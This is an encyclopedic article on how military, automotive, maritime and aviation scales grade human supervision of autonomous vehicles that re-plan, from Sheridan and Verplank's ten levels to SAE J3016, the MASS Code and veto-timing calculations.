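# Levels of human supervision for autonomous vehicles, and how vehicles that change their own plans are tested

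## What it means for a vehicle to change its own plan

An autonomous vehicle is a car, aircraft, boat or rover that carries out a task without a person at the controls. It works from a plan, which may be as broad as a list of places to survey or as narrow as the next few seconds of steering. Many of these vehicles can replace the plan while under way, which engineers call re-planning, for example when a road closes or the battery runs low.

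On some vehicles an operator has to approve a new plan, on others the operator can only cancel it, and often nobody sees it. Armed forces, regulators and manufacturers have written scales that grade these levels of supervision. Test engineers have to find out whether a vehicle is safe and useful when nobody can list in advance the plans it will make.

Suppose a driverless van delivering parcels reaches a street that a construction crew has closed. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for engineers who test autonomous military vehicles, includes a similar case. The van might take another street on its own, plan a detour and wait for a person to approve it, or pull over and call a control room.

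### The layers of a plan

*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) divides planning in a self-driving car into three layers. Route planning finds a path from the start to the destination. Behaviour planning picks manoeuvres, such as following the car ahead, changing lane or giving way. Trajectory planning works out the exact motion over the next few seconds.

Names for the top layer vary. *Design Space of Behaviour Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) calls it "mission planning" and covers it only briefly because ordinary satellite navigation devices already re-plan routes. Military writers use "mission" more broadly. In the National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005), a mission runs from launch to recovery and includes many smaller activities, so a new mission plan can change what the vehicle does as well as where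 it goes.

| Layer | What it settles | What changes at the closed street |
|---|---|---|
| Mission or route | Which deliveries to make, by which roads | The van goes by the next street |
| Manoeuvre | What to do in the traffic nearby | "Keep lane" gives way to "pull over" or "turn left" |
| Trajectory | Position and speed from moment to moment | The van brakes and curves towards the kerb |

Hu and colleagues describe the bottom layer, which contains most of the mathematics, as an optimal control problem. The planner divides the next few seconds into N steps. At step i the vehicle has a state xᵢ, which includes its position, and receives a control input uᵢ, such as acceleration and steering. The planner looks for the inputs that minimise the sum of the costs Jᵢ(xᵢ, uᵢ) plus a cost on the final state. Each state must follow from the one before according to the vehicle's dynamics, xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ,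 uᵢ). States and inputs must stay within fixed limits, and every xᵢ must lie in the obstacle-free region. That region shrinks when the crew's barrier comes into view. If the old solution now runs through the barrier, the planner has to find another.

Newer driving software separates the layers less clearly. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, contrasts modular systems, which have separate components for perception, prediction, planning and control, with end-to-end systems, in which one trained network turns sensor readings into driving commands. Engineers can usually trace a fault in a modular system to one component, which is often impossible in an end-to-end system. The model in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, and produces a written chain of reasoning, a manoeuvre and a trajectory of 64 points covering roughly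 the next six seconds. Navigation instructions are an optional input, so the route can still come from elsewhere. The layers remain a fair description of what a plan contains, even when the software has no separate component for each.

### The steps of a re-plan

An event triggers a re-plan, a planner generates a new plan, and the vehicle commits to it in place of the old one. The National Research Council described much the same sequence for naval vehicles, in which a "plan diagnosis" uses fresh information to assess whether the vehicle needs a new plan, the planning system produces one, and people authorise the use of weapons and some other activities.

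The trigger for a new plan can fail on its own, when a vehicle misses an event that should make it change course. *Waymo Robotaxis Started Entering Closed Construction Zones, Leading To Around 3,900 Recalls* (Greenbaum, 2026) reported that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, recalled about 3,900 of them in June 2026 after some had entered closed construction zones. Another recall followed in November, by which time California had barred the company from its freeways (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). According to Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, one of the incidents behind the ban involved a car that tried to drive past a rolling police road block. A car that continues into a closed lane has proposed no detour for a supervisor to approve or veto, so the approval step cannot catch an event that the vehicle missed.

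Generating a plan and committing to it are also separate steps, although on the road they happen almost at the same time. The planner in *DriveAnchor* (2026), which runs on thousands of vehicles, produces six candidate trajectories, and a program with fixed rules picks the one to drive. No person takes part, but a designer who wanted human consent would add it between these two steps. Under management by consent, a new plan takes effect only after a person approves it, whereas management by exception lets the plan take effect unless a person vetoes it in time.

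Hardly anyone wants either arrangement for trajectories, because trajectories change too fast. The small drone in *Muninn* (2026) re-plans its path ten times a second, so a person approving each plan would have to approve 36,000 an hour. The research vehicle in *ZeloS* (2025) averaged 37.5 milliseconds per planning cycle, or about 27 plans a second. Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports a median one-way delay between a car and its remote staff of about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A question and its answer therefore spend 300 to 500 milliseconds in transit, not counting the time the person needs to decide. In that time the ZeloS vehicle would have made between 8 and 13 new plans.

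Mission planning can happen on a very different timescale. NASA's Remote Agent software, which ran for several days aboard the Deep Space One probe, diagnosed faults and re-planned the probe's activities. Planners of that type could take hours on a large plan, according to the National Research Council. A change of street falls somewhere in between, and a dispatcher has time to look at the change.

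Constant planning also makes it hard to tell when a vehicle has changed its plan. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* with FrenetiX, an open-source planner that computes a new trajectory in every control cycle, whether or not the car needs a different one. They compare each trajectory with the previous one by adding up the distances ‖p(t) − q(t)‖ between the old planned position p(t) and the new one q(t), over all times t that both plans cover. They count a re-plan only if the total exceeds a set threshold, and then look for a likely cause, such as a nearby car, to discard routine changes. Apollo, the driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, makes this second check easier because it attaches a reason to each new trajectory. The number of re-plans at this layer therefore depends partly on the threshold the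 analyst chooses, whereas a change of street can be identified without one.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe the human part in all this by picturing a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. The Department of Defense distinguishes three positions that a person can have:

- Human in the loop: the machine recommends and a person must approve before it acts.
- Human on the loop: the machine acts while a person watches and can intervene.
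- Human out of the loop: the machine acts with no person watching or able to intervene in time.

The words "in time" go slightly beyond the Department's own definition, which refers only to operating without human oversight or intervention. They are based on an example the Department gives elsewhere, missile defence, where an incoming weapon may leave the operator too little time to respond effectively. Such an operator is out of the loop in practice, even if formally assigned to supervise. Finer scales, some with ten levels, subdivide these positions.

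The Department of Defense points out that one system may operate in any or all of these ways at different times, and the delivery van is an example of how easily this happens.

Suppose the van re-routes by itself. It detects the barrier, computes a detour by the next street and takes it. If a dispatcher is following the van on a screen and can cancel the detour before it turns, the dispatcher is on the loop. If the dispatcher is away from the screen, the human is out of the loop, though nothing on board the van has changed. The label describes the whole arrangement, including the people, so nobody can determine it from the software alone.

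Now suppose the van only proposes the detour. It slows down, sends the new route to the dispatcher and pulls in to the kerb if no answer comes. The dispatcher is in the loop only for the route. If a cyclist swerves in front of the van while it waits, the van brakes without anyone's approval. The National Research Council found it difficult to give a vehicle a single level of autonomy because a mission consists of many such activities, and designers may automate each to a different degree.

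The third version is closest to the military original. The van's software triggers the change of plan by pulling the van over, stopping it and signaling a control room. A remote operator then navigates the van through the construction zone, where a worker with a flag directs traffic through a single open lane. Once past the zone, the van goes back to driving itself.

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that meets an unusual arrangement of cones and sends a remote worker a question about which lane they close. The worker can answer, request a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The car's software evaluates the advice and can reject it. The worker does not drive the car, and engineers call this kind of help remote assistance.

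Here the remote worker makes a proposal and the car's software decides whether to accept it, which reverses the usual roles. None of the three definitions quite fits, since the worker neither approves the plan nor watches the car between requests. Watching continuously would take far more staff. By Waymo's count, about 70 remote workers were on duty at any one time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

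Testers have to examine the switches between supervision arrangements as well as the arrangements themselves. The Department of Defense wants trials with and without human involvement, including trials in which the design relies on a person to step in and nobody does. For the van, this means testing what happens when it calls the control room and nobody is there.

### New plans and new software

A van that takes a detour changes its plan without changing its software. When a vehicle learns in the field, however, its software changes as it works. The Department of Defense calls this dynamic learning and gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and afterwards avoids brown surfaces. Such a change may be barely noticeable, and it may also be a bad one, because plenty of safe ground is brown.

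Whether a vehicle uses offline or dynamic learning affects how long a test result stays valid. In offline learning, engineers train the software and then freeze it before use. With dynamic learning, the system may have changed since it was tested, so testers have to decide when to test again. In 2025, the Department described dynamic learning systems as not yet widespread.

A vehicle can plan differently in the same situation even when its software hasn't changed. The planner in *DriveAnchor* draws the starting points for its six candidate trajectories at random, so the same car could meet the same barrier twice and consider different trajectories. One successful test therefore doesn't show that the car will handle the barrier well every time.

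Manufacturers also deliberately change vehicles' software between trips. Waymo carried out its November recall through a software update, as Hogan reported, and the taxis stayed in service. Such an update raises the same question of whether old test results still apply, although it is neither a re-plan nor learning in the field.

### Some testing terms

Engineers do developmental testing while building a system, to find faults and check the design against its requirements. In operational testing, real users work with the finished system in realistic conditions to see whether it does its job. Verification checks whether a system meets its written specification, while validation checks whether it meets the need it was meant for, in the most realistic setting testers can arrange.

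A specification might require the van to find a legal detour within ten seconds of detecting a closed street. A van that does this every time passes verification, but it still fails validation if the detours are so long that the parcels arrive late.

Writing the specification is hard. The Department of Defense considers requirements for hardware, power and communications manageable, but finds that requirements for autonomous behaviour often are not, partly because whether a behaviour is desirable depends on the circumstances. For example, the van should usually turn back from the construction crew, but not if the worker with the flag is waving it through.

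## Scales that grade who approves a decision

In, on and out of the loop are broad positions. The best-known finer scale has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed what engineers then knew about remotely controlling undersea vehicles, and especially their mechanical arms. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and motors that a person operates remotely. It could work where it was too deep or too dangerous for a diver, but nobody yet knew how to build one that worked entirely alone. Sheridan and Verplank, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, therefore studied how a person and a modest computer could divide the job.

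An arm that T. L. Brooks was developing in their laboratory illustrates the idea. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator recorded steps in advance for the arm to grip the nut, give it half a turn, and pull. If the pull met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, and the program went back and turned it again. Neither "manual" nor "automatic" describes the arm well, because the program set the number of turns, while the operator chose the task, started it, and could stop it with a button or by pulling on the control stick.

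### The ten levels

The original table of levels was three pages long. Most later writers use the condensed version in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. The table here paraphrases that version and adds a column showing when a new plan takes effect.

| Level | What the computer does | When a new plan takes effect |
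|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | When the person carries it out |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | When the person carries it out |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | When the person carries it out |
| 4 | Suggests one option | When the person carries it out |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | After approval |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Unless the person vetoes it |
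| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | At once, followed by notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | At once, with notice on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | At once, perhaps with notice |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | At once, without notice |

Level 5 is the highest level at which the vehicle needs explicit consent. At this level, the delivery van at the closed street sends its proposed detour to the dispatcher and waits for approval, which is called management by consent. At level 6, the van sends the same proposal but takes the detour unless the dispatcher objects, which is called management by exception. At level 7, the van starts the detour before the dispatcher receives the message.

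Telling a person about an action afterwards can still be useful when the action is easy to undo. After a wrong turn, the dispatcher can send the van back or warn a customer about the delay. But an operator who learns that a weapon has already been fired has nothing left to decide. Whether a person at level 7 is on the loop or out of it therefore depends on the action as well as the software. Levels 8 to 10 differ mainly in how much the person finds out.

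### What silence means at level 6

Levels 5 and 6 can look the same on screen. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers software in which a person and a program analyse data together. It found only five of the ten levels in use, the highest being to act and then inform the human. One of the tools it describes sorts documents into topics. The tool proposes merging or splitting groups of documents, gives the user some time to accept or decline, and makes the change only if the user clicks "accept". This makes it level 5, despite the time limit. With the same buttons and time limit, it would be level 6 if it made the change when the time ran out.

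At level 6, a dispatcher who doesn't veto a detour may not have approved it. The dispatcher may have checked the detour and found nothing wrong, or may have been unsure, on the phone or cut off from the network. In every case the van takes the detour and its log contains no veto. To find out whether the dispatcher consented, an investigator would need to know how long the veto window was and whether anyone was looking at the screen.

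The two versions of the scale differ in how much time the person has to stop the computer. The 1978 table had the computer inform the person "in plenty of time to stop it", whereas the 2000 version allows only a restricted time. Two seconds would satisfy the newer wording but hardly the older one.

A veto can arrive in time only if d + n + r is less than the veto window W, where d is the time messages spend travelling in both directions, n is the time before the person notices the proposal, and r is the time the person needs to judge it. According to Waymo's figures, d is 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so n and r usually matter more.

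Suppose the dispatcher looks at each van once a minute and needs eight seconds to compare a detour with the map. If the veto window is 20 seconds and no alarm sounds, the dispatcher has to look within roughly the first 12 seconds. For a proposal that arrives at a random moment, this happens about one time in five. An alarm that the dispatcher notices within two seconds would make a veto possible almost every time, provided the dispatcher is at the desk and no other van needs attention.

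Some people want a legal or technical minimum for W. *minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show*, an article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. It argues that human judgement should be presumed unreliable in many situations when there is less time than that. Such a minimum would rule out the shortest windows, but it would not affect n, and a system could comply with no operator present.

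*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a way to supervise AI models that write, defend and test software. Ghanem compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. When the available time is shorter, he considers it impossible for a person to approve each action. The remaining choices are to let the machine act within limits a person has set beforehand, with a real-time veto, or not to automate the action. Ghanem's most important criterion is reversibility, which matters here because a veto may come too late for the first action and stop only later ones.

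He also suggests a way to detect a supervisor who has stopped supervising. If the machine is known to make mistakes and the operator never overrides it, the operator isn't really reviewing its work. If one in a hundred of the vans' detours is bad and a dispatcher has let 2,000 through without a veto, about 20 bad ones have gone past. The lack of vetoes is therefore poor evidence that anyone checked the other 1,980.

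Whether silence should mean yes or no depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the probability that an unreviewed plan is bad, H the harm a bad plan does, and D the harm from waiting for an answer. If nobody responds, going ahead does pH of harm on average, and waiting does D. If one unreviewed detour in a hundred is bad and a bad one wastes an hour, going ahead loses 0.6 minutes on average. If waiting for the dispatcher typically takes five minutes, the van should go.

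For a weapon that might hit the wrong target, H is so large that even a small p favours waiting. In missile defence D is enormous too, and designers are most tempted there to let the system act unless a person objects. An aircraft cannot pull over and wait, and D rises as its fuel runs down. The calculation assumes that p is known, which is optimistic for a new planner. Experiments with operators are needed to measure how often people catch a bad plan in the time available.

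### Four functions, each with its own level

A machine may do one part of a job alone and leave another to a person, so a single level cannot describe the whole job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each can have its own level from 1 to 10. The ten descriptions in the table fit selecting a decision best. For the other functions, a higher level roughly means that the machine does more of the work.

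In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) used the same four functions to describe the parts inside a vehicle that they call autonomous components, such as navigation by camera or software that monitors a spacecraft's health. They surveyed developers in 2019 and asked about each component's level of autonomy separately, since one vehicle may contain several components at different levels.

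The van's profile is different in each of the arrangements below. Only decision selection is given a numbered level, because the scale's descriptions were written for it.

| Function | Example at the closed street | Van proposes a detour | Van detours unless vetoed | Remote operator drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Cameras pick up the barrier | High | High | High |
| Analysing it | Working out that the street is closed | High | High | Low |
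| Selecting a decision | Choosing the detour | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Carrying it out | Steering and braking | High | High | Low |

The first two vans differ in only one cell, although a dispatcher would experience them very differently. The remote operator's van still collects the pictures automatically, but the operator has to interpret the flag worker's signals, choose a route and drive the van through.

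The four functions in the 2000 model also describe how work is divided when a Waymo car asks a remote worker which lane a row of cones closes, a case that fits none of the three positions around the loop. The worker does part of the analysis, and the car still selects its action. The functions also help identify what went wrong when the taxis entered closed construction zones. If the software failed to recognise the closure, the fault was in acquiring or analysing information rather than in selecting a route.

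Human approval can be a weaker check when the analysis behind it is highly automated. A dispatcher who approves a van's detour usually judges it from a map and a traffic estimate that the van's own software produced. If the software has misread the street, the dispatcher sees a detour that makes sense on the map but may not suit the actual street.

Ghanem has a formula for this kind of dependence, which he takes from older research on software reliability. He applies it to a program and its checker, but it works equally well for a planner and a dispatcher. Let b(x) be the probability that the planner proposes a bad plan in situation x, and t(x) the probability that the person misses the fault. If the two errors are independent within each situation, the share of cases in which a bad plan gets through is

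E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t),

where E is the average over all situations and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the planner and the person find the same situations difficult.

Suppose that half of all street closures are simple and half are confusing. The planner makes no mistakes at simple closures and proposes a bad detour at 10% of confusing ones. The dispatcher would miss 10% of bad detours at simple closures and 50% at confusing ones. The average error rate is 5% for the planner and 30% for the dispatcher, and multiplying these gives an estimate that 1.5% of closures end in an approved bad detour. The true figure is 2.5%, because all the bad proposals occur at confusing closures, where the dispatcher misses more of them.

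Ghanem's remedy is to have people form their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. The dispatcher would look at the camera picture and the street map before looking at the detour. This takes longer, so it needs a longer window. A level 5 label doesn't indicate whether the designers included this step.

### Authority that the pilot sets task by task

In all these examples the designer decides how much the machine may do. A British scheme for fighter pilots, called PACT (pilot authorisation and control of tasks), largely let the pilot decide this, task by task. It came out of the Cognitive Cockpit, a three-year UK Ministry of Defence research project. Taylor, Brown and Dickson described it in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, presented at a military symposium in April 2002.

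Most of PACT's six levels are named after Army terms for kinds of support, which military users already know. The last column gives the nearest equivalents on the ten-level scale.

| PACT level | What the computer does | What the pilot can do | Nearest of the ten levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Commanded | Nothing | Everything | 1 |
| 1, At Call | Advises when asked | Everything | 2 to 4 |
| 2, Advisory | Advises without being asked | Accept the advice | 2 to 4 |
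| 3, In Support | Advises, and acts if authorised | Authorise the action | 5 |
| 4, Direct Support | Acts on its advice unless the pilot revokes it | Revoke the action | 6 |
| 5, Automatic | Acts by itself | Interrupt | 7 or higher |

PACT also places consent and veto next to each other, at levels 3 and 4. The pilot can interrupt even at the top level, so PACT has no level at which the computer ignores the human.

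The pilot assigns tasks to levels in what Taylor and colleagues call contracts. The pilot can rely on preferred defaults, choose levels while planning the flight, or change them in the air by voice, touch screen or buttons on the controls. The computer can also change a level by itself, but only under rules the pilot has agreed to.

One such contract covers the release of chaff, the material an aircraft throws out to confuse radar. In the project's demonstration display, the default was level 5. In certain circumstances, such as when less than 30% of the chaff remained, the level could drop, but only to 4, 2 or 0. The pilot could look up the conditions for each change.

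Taylor and colleagues wanted to use these contracts for pilots who lose their sense of which way is up, a condition known as spatial disorientation. A pilot may be unaware of it, may notice it and try to cope, or may notice it and be unable to overcome it. They proposed a different set of levels for each case:

| Task | Pilot unaware | Pilot trying to cope | Pilot unable to cope |
|---|---|---|---|
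| Flight control | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Avoiding the ground | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Re-planning the mission | No change | 2 | 4 |
| Defence against threats | 3 | 4 | 4 |

In the last case, re-planning jumps from Advisory to Direct Support, skipping the level at which the pilot has to authorise the new plan. The pilot can veto the plan, but is least able to do so at that moment, and a pilot who has blacked out cannot do so at all. Any consent was given before the flight, when the pilot accepted the rule that raises the level. Taylor and colleagues accept this, and write of automating critical functions with "implicit or explicit pilot consent".

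PACT does, however, address whether anyone is looking. The Cognitive Cockpit included a module that estimated the pilot's condition from brain activity, heart rate, gaze direction and use of the controls. A second module tracked the aircraft and its surroundings, and a third compared the pilot's actions with the mission plan. The computer could therefore respond differently to a pilot who was silent because they were busy and one who was unconscious. A pilot who is disoriented without knowing it, the most insidious case, would show only weak bodily signs, so the system would have to rely mainly on the aircraft's unusual movements.

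The evidence for this was limited. In March 2001, the project demonstrated support for re-routing around threats under heavy workload. For disorientation, Taylor and colleagues offered only a proposal and a storyboard of an imagined mission, and wrote that sufficiently reliable monitoring of the pilot had yet to be developed. They also reported that operators had been hard to persuade of an earlier idea, a "safety net" that would temporarily override an incapacitated pilot, because it took away the pilot's authority. Contracts made in advance were partly a response to this objection.

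Drone operators have a related problem, but they supervise several aircraft instead of one cockpit. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) describes a simulated control station for several drones, built to compare ways of changing the level of autonomy during a mission. The operator's four tasks were allocation, route planning, image analysis and weapon control. Each task had its own levels of autonomy, from fully manual through intermediate steps to fully autonomous.

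Separate levels for each task make sense because a change in one task often forces a change in another. If a drone drops out, another may have to take over its target and will then need a new route. An operator might want to approve the new allocation, let the software plan the route, and keep weapons under manual control. Similarly, a dispatcher could approve which van takes over another van's parcels and let that van choose its route. With one level for the whole system, the operator would have to approve every route to keep control of the weapons.

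### The same choice for software agents

Frameworks published in 2026 apply these levels to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with some independence. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank and use five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Ghanem adapts the 2000 model into levels numbered from 0 to 4. At level 2 a person approves each action, such as a change to the code that checks passwords. At level 3 a person approves an "envelope" in advance, which is a class of reversible actions with limits on them, and can veto or halt the agent while it works. For example, an agent might block a suspicious network address by itself, as long as the block expires automatically. The two frameworks differ somewhat on the value of having a person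 approve every action. Liu and colleagues give an agent that needs a human for every action the lowest-risk mark on the supervision part of their risk score. Ghanem argues that people who must approve many actions become complacent, and that they would catch more errors by auditing a sample of what the agent did within a well-defined envelope.

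## Levels for cars, ships and civil aircraft, and the handover to a human

When a car maker describes a system as "Level 2" or "Level 4", the number comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016, not from Sheridan and Verplank's scale. J3016 has six levels, from 0 to 5, based on who drives the car and who deals with the situation when the automation cannot continue. The levels don't depend on whether anyone has to approve a new route.

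SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote the current text jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The main changes were a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). No newer edition had appeared by September 2026. ISO's equivalent document, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), was still current at that time but under review. Work on a replacement began in August 2023, according to an entry under the same title from DIN, the German standards body.

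### How the SAE levels are built

The dynamic driving task is what a driver does from moment to moment in traffic, including steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. BSI's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)*, a British definition of the term, gives time scales of milliseconds for steering corrections and seconds for choosing a lane or overtaking. The task excludes slower, strategic decisions, such as when to leave, where to go and which waypoints to use.

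The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

Fallback is the response to a fault that prevents the system from driving reliably, or to the vehicle leaving its operational design domain. A person can respond by driving on. For example, a system for motorway traffic jams may reach a crash and prompt the user to take over, and the user then steers around the crash. An automated fallback has to end in a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. The vehicle may stop in its lane or on the hard shoulder, or return to its depot.

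The answers to five questions determine a system's level. Does the system control either steering or speed? Does it control both? Does it also watch the road and respond to events? Does it perform the fallback? Does it work only in certain conditions?

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Limited conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
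| 1 | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3 | System | System | A person ready to take over | Yes |
| 4 | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5 | System | System | System | No |

A Level 2 driver has to monitor both the road and the system, and intervene without a prompt. At Level 3 the person can stop monitoring and only has to be receptive, which means able to notice a request to take over or an obvious fault such as a burst tyre. SAE International compares this to hearing a telephone ring without having been watching it. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request.

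A Level 3 system can depend on a person for the fallback, but a Level 4 system must perform it itself. Some Level 3 systems can stop by themselves where there is an empty hard shoulder, but they remain at Level 3 if they need a person to take over elsewhere. Someone asleep in the driver's seat is a passenger at Level 4 but still the designated fallback at Level 3, because the levels describe the roles the designer intended, not what people actually do.

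If the user is asleep and doesn't respond to a request to take over, a Level 3 car may stop in its lane. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and treats it as a function of the vehicle, separate from the automated driving system. A car's level doesn't depend on this function, so two Level 3 cars may respond very differently to an unresponsive user.

Testers can't measure a car's level either. The manufacturer assigns it according to the design intent, and SAE International considers it impossible to specify a set of tests that would determine it. A higher level doesn't always mean greater technical difficulty. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, yet a Level 3 car that drives on open roads in bad weather is harder to build. Each level applies to a feature of the car, so one car can have several, such as Level 2 on the motorway and Level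 4 when it parks itself.

### Level 4 vehicles at a closed street

Classifying a vehicle as Level 4 says little about how much it can re-plan, as two of SAE International's examples show. One vehicle carries passengers around a corporate campus on a route that the dispatcher sets. The other delivers supplies in a business district, where the dispatcher specifies the roads but not necessarily the routes.

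If a construction crew blocks the street ahead, the delivery vehicle can turn into the next permitted street without contacting anyone. The campus vehicle needs a new route from its dispatcher and may have to pull over until it gets one. Both vehicles are Level 4 because they do all the driving and perform their own fallback.

A third vehicle might propose a detour and wait for approval, and a fourth might give the dispatcher 20 seconds to object. These are levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, also called management by consent and management by exception. Both vehicles would still be at Level 4 on the SAE scale.

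The operational design domain can restrict re-planning indirectly. Another of the standard's examples is a truck that takes parts from a port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, with an operational design domain that includes only the prescribed roads. If one of those roads closes, the truck has to stop or hand over to a person, because any detour is outside its domain. A truck with the same software and a wider domain could take the detour.

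SAE International calls the combination of a level and an operational design domain a usage specification. Even a usage specification doesn't determine who may change the route. SAE acknowledges that fleets of taxis or delivery vehicles may automate the timing, route and choice of destination, for purposes that a dispatcher defines, but its standard assigns no levels to these decisions. A buyer would have to look in the fleet's dispatching rules to find out who may make them.

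The scale is more informative about the lower layers of a plan. At Level 2, the car's steering takes effect unless the driver corrects it, so the driver is on the loop for trajectories. A Level 3 car plans its own manoeuvres while the user may be looking elsewhere, so the user is out of the loop until the car issues a takeover request or something obviously breaks.

### Remote driving and remote assistance

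A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time, for example by steering and braking, and can overrule the automated system. In remote assistance, the automated system does all the driving, and a distant person gives it information or advice when it meets a situation it can't manage. SAE International avoids the word "teleoperation" because writers use it inconsistently.

The standard's example of remote assistance is a vehicle that can't get past unannounced roadworks. A person elsewhere gives it a new path around them, and the vehicle drives along it by itself. Waymo's remote workers give similar help when they tell a car which lane is closed. But the operator who steers the delivery van through a construction zone is driving remotely.

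The difference between the two does not depend on distance. Someone in the back seat who parks the car by holding down a button on the key is a remote driver, because they watch for obstacles and release the button to stop the car.

An assistant may also give a vehicle revised goals or tasks, but choosing a destination or deciding when a trip starts is dispatching, even if the same person does both jobs. If a fleet operator wants to know who approved a detour, it therefore has to record which role the person was in at the time.

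Remote driving can affect a vehicle's level. A vehicle that sometimes relies on a remote person to perform the fallback is at Level 3. If it parks safely and a remote driver later brings it back to the depot, it can still be at Level 4, because it reached a minimal risk condition without help.

### Degrees of autonomy for ships

In 2018 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, introduced four degrees of autonomy (reproduced in the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions*, 2020). At degree 1, seafarers operate a ship that has some automated functions. At degree 2, people control the ship from elsewhere with seafarers on board, and at degree 3 they do so with nobody on board. At degree 4, the ship's operating system makes decisions by itself.

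These degrees combine two different matters, where the people are and who decides. None of them distinguishes a ship that needs approval for a new course from one that changes course unless someone objects. Some industry scales do, although their vocabulary is a trap:

| Scale | Acts only after approval | Acts unless vetoed | Acts, then reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Marine Industries Alliance | Directed | Delegated | Monitored |
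| Bureau Veritas, a certification company | Human delegated | No separate level | Human supervised |

On a "delegated" ship in the British scheme, a proposal takes effect if nobody vetoes it in time, but on a "human delegated" ship in the Bureau Veritas scheme, a person has to confirm the decision, so an unanswered proposal should not take effect. A remote operator who moved from one fleet to the other could make a serious mistake by assuming that "delegated" means the same thing in both.

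In May 2026 IMO adopted the MASS Code, a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. It took effect on 1 July and is voluntary. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes a plan to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032. The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from ashore.

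The text of the Code, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), defines a mode of operation by whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated and whether people are on board. Each function has its own mode, so a ship with a full engine-room crew can still have autonomous navigation. The Code's definition of a "control action" covers acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying it out, the same four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens graded separately.

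A car's minimal risk condition is a stop, but a ship that stops its engines can drift onto rocks or into a shipping lane. The Code therefore requires a predefined fallback state for when the ship can't keep within its operating limits. The fallback response includes entering that state, staying in it safely and eventually recovering from it.

### AI levels for civil aircraft

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, has four broad levels for AI, based on the relationship between the system and its human user. Level 0 covers information that doesn't involve a decision. In EASA's guidance for Levels 1 and 2, Level 1 AI enhances human capabilities, while Level 2 AI works in a team with people and can make decisions automatically under human oversight. Level 3 is "advanced automation", in which the user may be remote or not present at all.

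These levels come closer than SAE's to grading authority over decisions. Software that suggests a new route around a storm fits Level 1, and software that selects the route while a pilot oversees it fits Level 2. But "oversight" could mean that the pilot must approve the route or that the pilot can cancel it, so a pilot would still need to know what happens if they do nothing.

The rules are at an early stage. According to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace, EASA's first formal proposal for technical guidance covers Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal was due in 2026 to apply that guidance to the separate branches of aviation. EASA has also warned that putting a human in the loop isn't enough by itself.

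### How long a handover takes

SAE Levels 2 and 3 both depend on a person who can take over. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers need to take over after a request or a critical event. The studies' mean times averaged about 2.7 seconds but ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds.

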